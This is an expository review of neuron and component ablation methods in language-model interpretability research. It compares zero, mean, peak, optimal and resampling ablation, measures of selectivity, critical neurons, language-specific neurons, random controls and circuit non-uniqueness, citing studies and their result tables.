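In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed a replacement value for neurons whose activations are unevenly distributed. They suggest that a neuron has a default activation, usually near zero, and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. To estimate this default, they sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest bin. For the neuron that is at 0 on nine tokens out of ten, the estimate is about 0.

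They tested the idea on coordinates of attention layers, replacing random groups of them in three language models and an image classifier. The table shows accuracy after they replaced half of these coordinates:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Average | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
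| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Values from other inputs | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% | 39.3% |

In the language models, accuracy was 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points higher with peak ablation than with the other constants. This lead was clearly larger than the variation between random groups in Mistral, but the two were about the same size in OPT and RoBERTa. When the researchers replaced 90% of the coordinates in RoBERTa, zeros worked better than peaks. Most coordinates had distributions that were symmetrical around zero, so the three constants were usually similar. MLP neurons often have more lopsided distributions, which would make the choice of constant matter more, but the experiment didn't include them.

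Resampling did much more damage, partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. This is a harsher test than taking values from another question of the same kind, as Yavuz did.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can remove information the model needs (deletion) or insert misleading information (spoofing). If a neuron's activation normally indicates that a sentence is about John, replacing it with a value for Mary deletes "John" but also gives later layers the false information that the sentence is about Mary. Li and Janson wanted to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

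Their method replaces the activation with the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x; a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the activation fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. E is the average over inputs. They find a* by starting from the average activation and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the loss.

No replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. Suppose a method replaces an activation with 0 half the time and 3 half the time, and the loss is 0.4 with 0 and 0.2 with 3. The method's expected loss is 0.3, so always using 3 would be better. In general, a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might use, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Any extra loss from using zeros, averages or resampled values must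 therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They ablated each attention head and MLP layer separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 88.9% as much as patching. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the replacement value.

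Li and Janson also searched for the best circuit that kept only 1,000 connections between components, which meant replacing many signals at once. The best circuit under optal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under patching, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. How complete a circuit appears therefore depends heavily on what researchers write into the rest of the model. Li and Janson didn't test small groups of MLP neurons, so these results don't show how large the differences would be there.

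Optimal ablation takes a lot of compute in studies of subsets, because the best constant for one neuron depends on which others are removed. Testing every subset of 12 neurons, as Yavuz did, would require thousands of separate optimisations. The constants can also adapt to a narrow task. If the answer is "Paris" in 90% of the prompts, the optimised constants may promote "Paris", making a group that distinguishes between cities look less important than it is. A set of prompts with balanced answers would reduce this problem.

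### Comparisons on selected groups

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent comparison on MLP neurons. They used pairs of problems with different correct answers to find the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that mattered most for each task. They then measured the fall in accuracy on other tasks from the same domain, counting a pair as correct only if the model solved both problems.

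| Domain | Patching from the other problem | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Patching did the most damage in every domain. Han and colleagues explain that the patched-in values push the model towards the wrong answer, while zeros and averages mostly remove information. The selection method probably contributed too, since it ranked neurons by the estimated effect of patching.

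That ranking may also explain why zeroing wasn't consistently worse than mean ablation, in contrast to Yavuz's result. Han and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two problems by a gradient. A neuron with an activation of 2.5 on both problems would score zero, however much the model relied on it. Yavuz's ranking multiplied the activation itself by a gradient, so the same neuron could rank first. The replacement therefore affects which neurons researchers select as well as how much damage they find.

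For some groups, replacing activations with zeros has a similar effect to replacing them with averages. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on a set of mathematical word problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Most of the drop with zeros must therefore have come from losing signals that varied between inputs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani experimented on circuits of neurons and larger components using zeros, then repeated the experiments with averages and reached the same conclusions.

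Replacing activations with an average can disrupt a model more than replacing them with zeros, or give more variable results. In tests on reward models, which score the responses of other language models, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation of neurons gave more variable results than zeroing. It also matters what researchers average, because a value that is normal for one coordinate of the residual stream can be very unusual for another. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) appears to have used one average for all the residual stream coordinates in a model. Replacing random coordinates with this value lowered accuracy on grammar tests by 5.82%, compared with 1.68% for zeros.

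### Matching the replacement to the claim

Zero ablation suits the claim that a model depends on a group's whole contribution, or that the neurons could be deleted to make the model smaller. Mean ablation can understate how much deletion would harm performance, because it keeps the group's mean contribution to the layer's output. Mean ablation can still be useful in practice, since deleting the neurons and adding that mean contribution to the layer's output as a fixed term has exactly the same effect.

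Resampling or mean ablation is better suited to testing whether neurons carry information about a concept, but the reference inputs have to vary in that concept. Shilov and colleagues zeroed the "an" community on prompts that all ended in "an". Replacing the activations with values from other such prompts might change little, even if the neurons respond specifically to "an", because the word is always the same. Values from prompts ending in "a" would provide a better test.

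Patching can support the more specific claim that a group of neurons carries a particular value, such as the name of a city. The model should switch to the answer that the source input implies, and values from different sources should produce correspondingly different answers. Damage to the original answer isn't enough evidence, since misleading values can cause it in many ways.

Optimal ablation is most useful when mean ablation does damage and it is unclear whether missing information or unusual activation values are the cause. If the damage remains with the best constants, the model depends on something that varies with the input. If mean ablation leaves the predictions unchanged, training better constants is unnecessary, because they couldn't do more damage by the same measure. For neurons that are usually at rest, peak ablation is an alternative that takes less compute, though it doesn't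 guarantee the least damage.

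## Side effects on other concepts and on general ability

Ablating a group can also change predictions that have nothing to do with the concept under study. Selectivity is how far an intervention changes the target concept while leaving everything else intact. One simple measure is the ratio

selectivity = target effect / collateral effect,

where the collateral effect is the average change on other concepts or on ordinary text. Larger groups usually have larger target effects, but they aren't necessarily more selective.

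### Comparing interventions at equal target effect

Suppose researchers want to make a model less likely to produce football terms, and they also measure the average margin on other topics.

| Intervention | Fall in football margin | Average fall on other topics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing neuron A | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Removing A and four other neurons | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Scaling all five neurons to 60% | 2 | 1 | 2 |

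Removing the group affects football more than removing A does, but it does 12.5 times as much damage elsewhere, partly because it is a stronger intervention. To separate strength from selectivity, researchers can weaken the group intervention until it affects football only as much as removing A does. In the last row, which assumes that effects are proportional to the change in activations, the weakened intervention still does five times as much damage as removing A. Removing A can't lower the football margin by 5, so a researcher who needs an effect that large has to compare the group with other groups.

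Comparing the ratios alone can be misleading because they often change with the strength of the intervention. Accuracy on other topics stays the same until the correct answers no longer score higher than the alternatives, so a group could seem to have no side effects until the researchers add one more neuron.

Ablating a single neuron is not always more selective than ablating a group. In the earlier example with six phrases and four neurons, removing neuron 1 halves the signal for "social security" and for two other phrases. Halving the activations of neurons 1 and 2 also halves the signal for "social security", but it removes only a quarter of the signal from each of four other phrases. The total collateral loss is the same, but it is divided among four phrases instead of two, so it is less likely to change the model's answer for any one of them.

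Researchers can also compare the target effects of ablations that do equal damage to a model's overall language ability. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) suggests doing this by varying how much researchers remove. In that paper, an ablation made a model worse at predicting brain activity but also greatly raised its perplexity, so some of the decline in prediction might have come from general damage.

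Ablating a group of neurons can have side effects for two main reasons. Some of the neurons may be polysemantic, so removing them also harms the model's handling of other concepts. Others may support almost everything the model does, so removing them harms predictions on any subject. Either could explain why removing NEAT's clusters made GPT-2 large worse at recognising both genders. Zeroing neurons can also do damage by causing a constant shift in the residual stream. Mean ablation avoids this shift.

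### Neurons that serve several concepts

Words with two senses, such as "match" and "light", can be used to test whether ablating the neurons for one concept affects another. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared neurons that distinguish between a word's senses with an equal number of "sense-blind" neurons that do not. Across 53 words in GPT-2, mean ablation of the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences that used that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. Ablating the sense-blind neurons changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively.

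The paper describes the sense-selective ablation as 6.6 times as specific as the sense-blind ablation. But the sense-blind ablation hardly affected the target sense. A fairer comparison would ablate enough sense-blind neurons to raise perplexity on the target sense by 0.55, as the sense-selective ablation did.

If a polysemantic neuron responds at different strengths to different concepts, researchers may be able to suppress it for only one of them. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* with a method called NeuronLens. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream after one layer, mostly the second-to-last, and their concepts are the classes in text classification tasks, such as sports or business news.

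For each class, they ranked the coordinates by average absolute activation and selected the top 30% or 50%, depending on the model. They then calculated each coordinate's mean μ and standard deviation σ on texts from that class. NeuronLens sets a coordinate to zero only if its current activation is in the range

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ].

For example, if a coordinate's activations for sports have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, NeuronLens zeroes an activation of 5 but leaves one of 8 unchanged.

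The activations for each class roughly followed a normal distribution, so this range contains about 99% of the target class's activations. NeuronLens should therefore affect that class almost as much as zeroing the whole coordinate does, which makes the two methods easy to compare. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points. The news task has four classes, and DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia articles, has 14.

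| Model and task | Target class, always zeroed | Target class, NeuronLens | Other classes, always zeroed | Other classes, NeuronLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

NeuronLens was more selective in all four comparisons, but in Llama the other classes still lost about half to two thirds of their accuracy. GPT-2 may have done better because the researchers had trained it on these tasks, while Llama had only a few examples in its prompt.

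The remaining damage occurs partly because the range is so wide. If another class has the same standard deviation and a mean 1σ away, about 93% of its activations also fall within the range. If the mean is 3σ away, 31% still do. The method can therefore protect another class only through coordinates where the two classes are far apart. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions overlap too much to separate the concepts completely.

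As the range widened for GPT-2 on the news task, damage to the target class levelled off at about 2.4σ. Accuracy on the other classes stayed above 93% until 2.7σ and fell to 88% at 4.5σ. Widening the range beyond 2.4σ therefore only added side effects.

Some failures are not visible in the averages. When the target was one particular class of the four news classes, NeuronLens lowered GPT-2's accuracy on the other three by 8.0 points, while always zeroing the coordinates lowered it by 2.4. NeuronLens also lowered the average probability of the correct answer for those three classes by 51.0 points, compared with 3.7 for always zeroing. Leaving some activations intact while zeroing others might have created combinations that the model rarely encounters.

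NeuronLens also intervenes less often on text from other classes. Some of its advantage could come from this alone, even if the ranges had no connection to the concept. Haider and colleagues could test this with arbitrary ranges that cover the same share of activations. The method selects such a large part of one layer that its results may not apply to small groups of MLP neurons.

### Neurons that the whole model depends on

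The search by Qin and colleagues for small sets of neurons that ruin a model's predictions had two steps:

1. Add random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text 100 times, and rank the neurons by the average change in their activations.
2. Zero the neurons cumulatively in that order until perplexity on the text is at least ten times as high as normal.

Each model had between 3 and 45 critical neurons, and the models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of these neurons were in the step that computes an MLP layer's output, so many appear to be coordinates of that output. The researchers then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

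| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Ablating critical neurons raised perplexity by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, although the summary by Qin and colleagues links that increase to a 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model's perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, which is still a collapse. Three models with about 70 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks after their critical neurons were ablated.

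The damaged Llama-3.3-70B had a higher perplexity than the roughly 128,000 it would have had by giving every token the same probability. It had become confident in the wrong tokens, and it answered simple questions with strings of slashes.

In most models, perplexity stayed close to normal while the researchers removed the first neurons, then rose steeply. Removing any one critical neuron by itself had little effect. The increase was much smaller in some models. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing 1,000 neurons raised perplexity less than a hundredfold.

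The critical neurons were the same for texts on different subjects and in five languages, as long as the text had at least ten tokens. Ablating the neurons found in an instruction-tuned model also ruined the related base model. This consistency suggests they have a general function, so a group that includes them could seem essential for almost any concept.

The number of neurons in a group is a poor predictor of the side effects of removing it. In three of the largest models, removing the 1,000 neurons with the highest activations raised perplexity only modestly, while removing three to seven critical neurons caused a collapse.

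### Neurons for one language

Language is a useful test of selectivity because researchers can measure the same ability in many languages. In early work on such groups, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron had a positive activation on text in each language. They divided these frequencies by their sum to get shares pₖ, and calculated the entropy

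H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where the sum runs over the languages. A neuron that fires only on French has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally often on three languages has an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that rarely fired in any language.

In LLaMA-2, zeroing the neurons for one language mostly raised perplexity in that language. The side effects were larger when the 70-billion-parameter version wrote answers to questions, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10:

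| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62, slightly more than the Spanish score, which fell by 1.50. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons also harmed unrelated languages, lowering the French score by 1.00 and the Spanish score by 1.02, compared with 0.96 for Vietnamese. The Chinese score fell by only 0.37.

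French, Spanish and Vietnamese all use the Latin alphabet, so some of these neurons may respond to the script rather than the language. When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered one question in a mix of Traditional Chinese characters and English, which also fits this explanation.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the role of script by transliterating text into the Latin alphabet. In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons associated with Hindi in its usual script barely overlapped with those associated with the same sentences in Latin letters. Shuffling the words changed the set of neurons much less. A group of "Hindi neurons" may therefore be specific to one script, and removing it might leave the model's ability to process romanised Hindi largely intact.

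Related languages also share many neurons in newer models. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied the entropy method to 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's group. Removing the whole Swedish group would therefore remove most of the Danish group too.

Removing shared neurons doesn't always cause large side effects. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) found that removing both a language's specific neurons and those it shares with some other languages raised perplexity in that language more than removing the specific neurons alone, while the effect on other languages remained small. The paper suggests that the shared neurons are spread fairly evenly over many languages, so each of the others loses only a few.

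Whether a group seems to matter can also depend on the task. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages. XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD requires the model to answer a question with words from a passage. In Llama 3.1, zeroing the neurons for the test language had these effects:

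| Language | XNLI accuracy | XQuAD exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 80.5% → 79.8% | 41% → 32% |
| Hindi | 75.0% → 74.4% | 38% → 23% |
| Urdu | 70.0% → 68.5% | not tested |
| Chinese | not tested | 56% → 33% |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing raises perplexity without significantly reducing task performance. This is true of XNLI but not of these XQuAD results. One likely reason is that XQuAD requires the model to write in the test language, while XNLI only requires it to choose a label. When the researchers selected neurons by another method, zeroing them hardly changed the XQuAD scores, so the result also depends on which neurons they zero.

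Ablating a group of neurons can stop a model from answering in the expected language but leave it able to give a relevant answer in another. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) switched off 1,000 neurons that help convert a model's internal representations into the output language. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, then often produced repetitive text, but some of its answers were coherent and relevant in a different language, such as Chinese instead of Japanese. Scoring only Japanese fluency would count these answers as failures, even though they addressed the question.

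### Scaling down instead of removing

If a group's effects on its target and on other concepts are both proportional to the change in activations, halving the group's activations instead of setting them to zero halves both effects, so their ratio stays the same. Partial scaling improves selectivity only if it reduces the effects on other concepts by a larger fraction than the effect on the target.

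Suppose a group of neurons adds 4 to the margins of both a target answer and an unrelated answer, and these margins are 2 and 3 when the group is intact. Scaling the group to 40% lowers both margins by 2.4, so the target answer becomes wrong and the unrelated one stays correct. Removing the group lowers both margins by 4, which makes both answers wrong.

Haider and colleagues found a similar pattern on DBPedia. They compared halving the selected coordinates with a form of full removal, in which each coordinate is replaced by its average on Wikipedia text. The accuracy figures are for one target class, while the perplexity figures cover all 14 classes.

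| Change to the coordinates | Target class | Other classes | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, always | −100.0 points | −76.6 points | 7.4 to 8.8 |
| Average, only in the target range | −100.0 | −53.8 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Half, always | −97.4 | −41.1 | 2.9 to 3.7 |
| Half, only in the target range | −97.0 | −28.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

Halving reduced accuracy on the target class almost as much as full replacement did, but damaged the other classes much less. Target accuracy can't fall below zero, so once it gets close, a stronger intervention can only add damage to other classes. Perplexity depended more on whether the researchers limited the change to the target range. None of these interventions lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by more than 4.5 points, so researchers using only that test would have missed most of the damage to ordinary text prediction.

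For neurons that the whole model depends on, the difference between scaling and removal can be enormous. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the critical neurons in two models by different constants and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Multiplier | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
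| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, so it can rise steeply even when the loss rises steadily. But the loss also jumped. In Llama-3.3-70B, the loss rose by only 0.1 when the multiplier fell from 1 to 0.5, and by 5.9 when the multiplier fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

Qin and colleagues attribute the sudden collapse to a tightly connected circuit whose neurons can partly compensate for each other. The collapse may instead occur because the neurons jointly produce one large signal and the model fails when that signal becomes too weak. This would explain why the model tolerates losing a few neurons or moderately weakening all of them. It also fits the finding that reversing the activations did far less harm than zeroing them, since reversal preserves the signal's size.

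If a group chosen for a concept included such neurons, halving the group's activations might weaken the concept without ruining the model, while zeroing them would ruin both. The safe range of scaling could differ between models, so researchers would have to measure side effects at several strengths.

Researchers can also add to activations instead of overwriting them. Gurgurov and colleagues tested both methods for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. They zeroed the neurons for the question's language and either added each target-language neuron's average activation to its current value or replaced the current value with that average. With the top 5% of neurons, adding succeeded 55.4% of the time and replacing succeeded 42.8% of the time. They suggest that adding is less disruptive, which makes sense because it preserves how the activations vary between inputs. But these success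 rates measure only the target effect, and adding could still have larger side effects on other abilities.

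## Checks that a claim about a group needs

If ablating a group of neurons changes the output in the expected way, researchers may conclude that the neurons implement a concept. That conclusion can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate. Ablating any group of that size might have had the same effect, or the effect might disappear on new prompts. Other neurons might do the job equally well, or the group might have a different function from the one in its label.

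### Random controls

In Cammarata's *Lion King* demonstration, according to Yavuz, removing the 18 selected neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. This control matched the number of neurons and their layers, but a control should also match how active the neurons are on the test prompts. If only 5% of a layer's neurons are active on a given input, 12 random neurons include fewer than one active neuron on average. Zeroing them has almost no effect, so nearly any 12 active neurons would seem unusually important by comparison.

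In the experiment on capital cities, Yavuz also used a control group of highly active neurons with low estimated effects. But choosing neurons for their low effects makes it easy for the tested group to show a larger effect. A fairer control would be a random sample of neurons with similar activations.

One random group is rarely enough. Yavuz drew one for each two-fact question, and none of them changed the answer in 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B. If a random group has a probability q of changing the answer, the probability of seeing no changes in 11 independent trials is (1 − q)¹¹. This stays above 5% until q reaches

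1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24,

so at 95% confidence random groups could still change the answer up to about 24% of the time. Pooling the 32 trials from all three models would lower the limit to about 9%, but the models shared many of the questions, so the trials weren't fully independent. The selected groups changed the answer in 28 of the 32 trials, which is still clearly better.

To test one particular group, researchers can draw B random groups and count how many, r, have an effect at least as large. The p-value, which is the probability of such a large effect if the group were just another random draw, is

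p = (r + 1) / (B + 1).

As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, the lowest possible p-value from a comparison with B random groups is 1/(B + 1). With 99 random groups, p can't be lower than 0.01, however large the tested group's effect is. Testing many groups requires more random groups for each one. A simple correction for testing 100 groups divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 100, and reaching 0.0005 takes at least 1,999 random groups for each group tested.

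The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. Standard methods, without a correction for the number of tests, found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar result in a version of BERT with random weights, where some components of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. Running the entire search on a randomised network is therefore another useful control. If the search finds a "sentiment group" there too, finding one in the trained network is little evidence of what the model has learned.

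Ablating neurons selected for their large effects should have more effect than ablating random neurons, whatever the selected neurons' function is, so even a very low p-value doesn't show that they are connected to a concept. Li and Subramani used a more demanding control, comparing the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

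Suppose ablating any one of 1,000 neurons has no effect on the margin on average, but the measured effects on a small set of prompts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten largest measured reductions in the margin will average about 0.27. If the effects add up, ablating all ten neurons will lower the margin by about 2.7 on those prompts but won't change it on average on new ones. Ablating the best single neuron will seem to lower it by only about 0.3. Choosing neurons by their measured effects can therefore exaggerate the effects of both groups and single neurons, as well as the advantage of groups.

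When researchers try several group sizes or numbers of clusters and report the best result, that result may be due to luck. If 20 independent settings each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The small gender gap that Kavuri and colleagues found for their "cluster of 33" could be an example.

Researchers should choose the neurons, the group size and any thresholds on one set of prompts, then test the fixed group on another. The test prompts should also vary in form. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on versions of the same task that differed in features such as the number of people mentioned. In 86 of 136 pairs of versions, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version, and in some pairs neither did. A group chosen with a single sentence template may therefore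 explain only part of a task.

New prompts don't catch every mistake. Yavuz's group for capital cities, which carried a nearly constant signal, had a similar effect on new questions.

### What neurons encode and what the model uses

Researchers often select neurons with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) examined this practice in a multilingual version of BERT, using grammatical properties such as tense and gender. The neurons in this study were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP neurons.

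One study compared three rankings of coordinates. Two came from different kinds of probe. The third came from averaging each coordinate separately over the words with each value of a property, such as masculine and feminine gender, and ranking the coordinates by the difference between the averages, without a probe.

Earlier studies had judged a ranking of neurons by how accurately the probe that produced it could predict the property from the top k neurons, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Antverg and Belinkov also tested each probe with random rankings, reversed rankings and those from other methods, across 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with random or even the lowest-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. Part of the accuracy of one of the probes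 came from memorising which words had which property.

A probe can also show that neurons encode a property without showing that the model uses that information. To test whether it does, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the activations of the top-ranked neurons from the average for one value of the property towards the average for another. They counted how often the model then predicted the same word in a different form, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps". The ranking that had worked best for probing small groups generally did worst on this test. Ranking neurons by the difference in their averages generally did best, although it had usually trailed in the probing tests.

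The choice of intervention mattered even more than the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing 50 coordinates made the model wrong about 1% of words, and none of the errors was the right word in the wrong gender. Shifting 50 coordinates made it wrong about 49%, and 37% were the right word in the wrong gender. But the shift was extreme, moving the top coordinate by eight times the difference between the averages. The result shows that these coordinates can control a word's gender, but not that the model depends on them.

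### Why a sufficient group may not be the mechanism

A group that passes all of these tests may be one of many that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. These circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each as combinations of logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

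Some of these explanations may be very similar, because a single extra connection makes a circuit count as different. In a less exhaustive search, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to about 910,000 for those with five. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger but also have far more to learn, so it is hard to predict from these experiments how many explanations they allow.

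In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative sets of connections in GPT-2 that could complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They first searched for a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that could do the task with all other connections set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

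| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with only this set | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with everything except this set | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sets share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. By the usual standards, each set is both sufficient and necessary. In 20 searches, the average accuracy was 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in every set.

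Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use, but their table gives a reason to doubt this. Removing set A leaves 1,193 of set B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the thousands of connections outside both sets interfere with B. If they interfere, B could do the task in isolation without being responsible for it in the intact model. The search also optimises each set to work with everything else switched off, which never happens in normal use.

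The number of alternative sets depends on how much of the model's behaviour a set has to reproduce. With another search method, the two least similar sets shared 6.4% of their connections when they only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Requiring a low KL divergence as well as the right answer should therefore rule out many alternatives.

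Chen and colleagues also found three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Someone who removed them only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

The choice of selection method can affect which parts of a network end up in a circuit more than the choice of task does. When Li and Subramani applied two attribution methods to the same task, the circuits shared 23% of their components and 16% of their neurons. The circuits had 56% in common when they applied one of these methods to two different tasks.

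These experiments mostly concern connections and larger components, but Yavuz's disjoint subsets show that neurons can also be interchangeable. A sufficient group preserves the behaviour when the other neurons considered are removed, but calling it "the mechanism" implies that the intact model produces the behaviour only through this group. To support this stronger claim, researchers need to search for alternative groups, using other selection methods and a penalty for reusing neurons, and report how much the groups they find overlap.

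### Pathways that the model doesn't normally use

Patching can change the output through a route that is inactive in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this for patching along a direction, which copies one weighted mixture of activations from a source input and leaves everything else unchanged.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, their activations are x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Neuron 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because its activation is always 0. Neuron 3 carries the signal. Suppose that the current input is 1 and the source input is 5:

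| What is patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| An equal mixture of neurons 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 separately | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |

Patching the mixture works as well as patching neuron 3, although neither neuron 1 nor neuron 2 normally affects the output. The mixture's value differs between the two inputs because of neuron 1, and the patch spreads this difference over both neurons, which switches on neuron 2. This can't happen in the same way with whole neurons, because copying each activation separately leaves neuron 2 at 0, its value on the source input (last row).

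Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would make the model treat the names as if they were in the opposite order. Patching along this direction lowered the margin between the names by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output reduced the drop to 13.5%. Patching every neuron in the layer increased the margin by 8%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

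Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can make a correct explanation look false. In the three-neuron network, raising neuron 3 by 2 and lowering neuron 2 by 1 does not change the output, so even neuron 3's own direction has a disconnected part. Without that part, patching neuron 3 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information, not illusions, and note that similar situations arise with ordinary patching.

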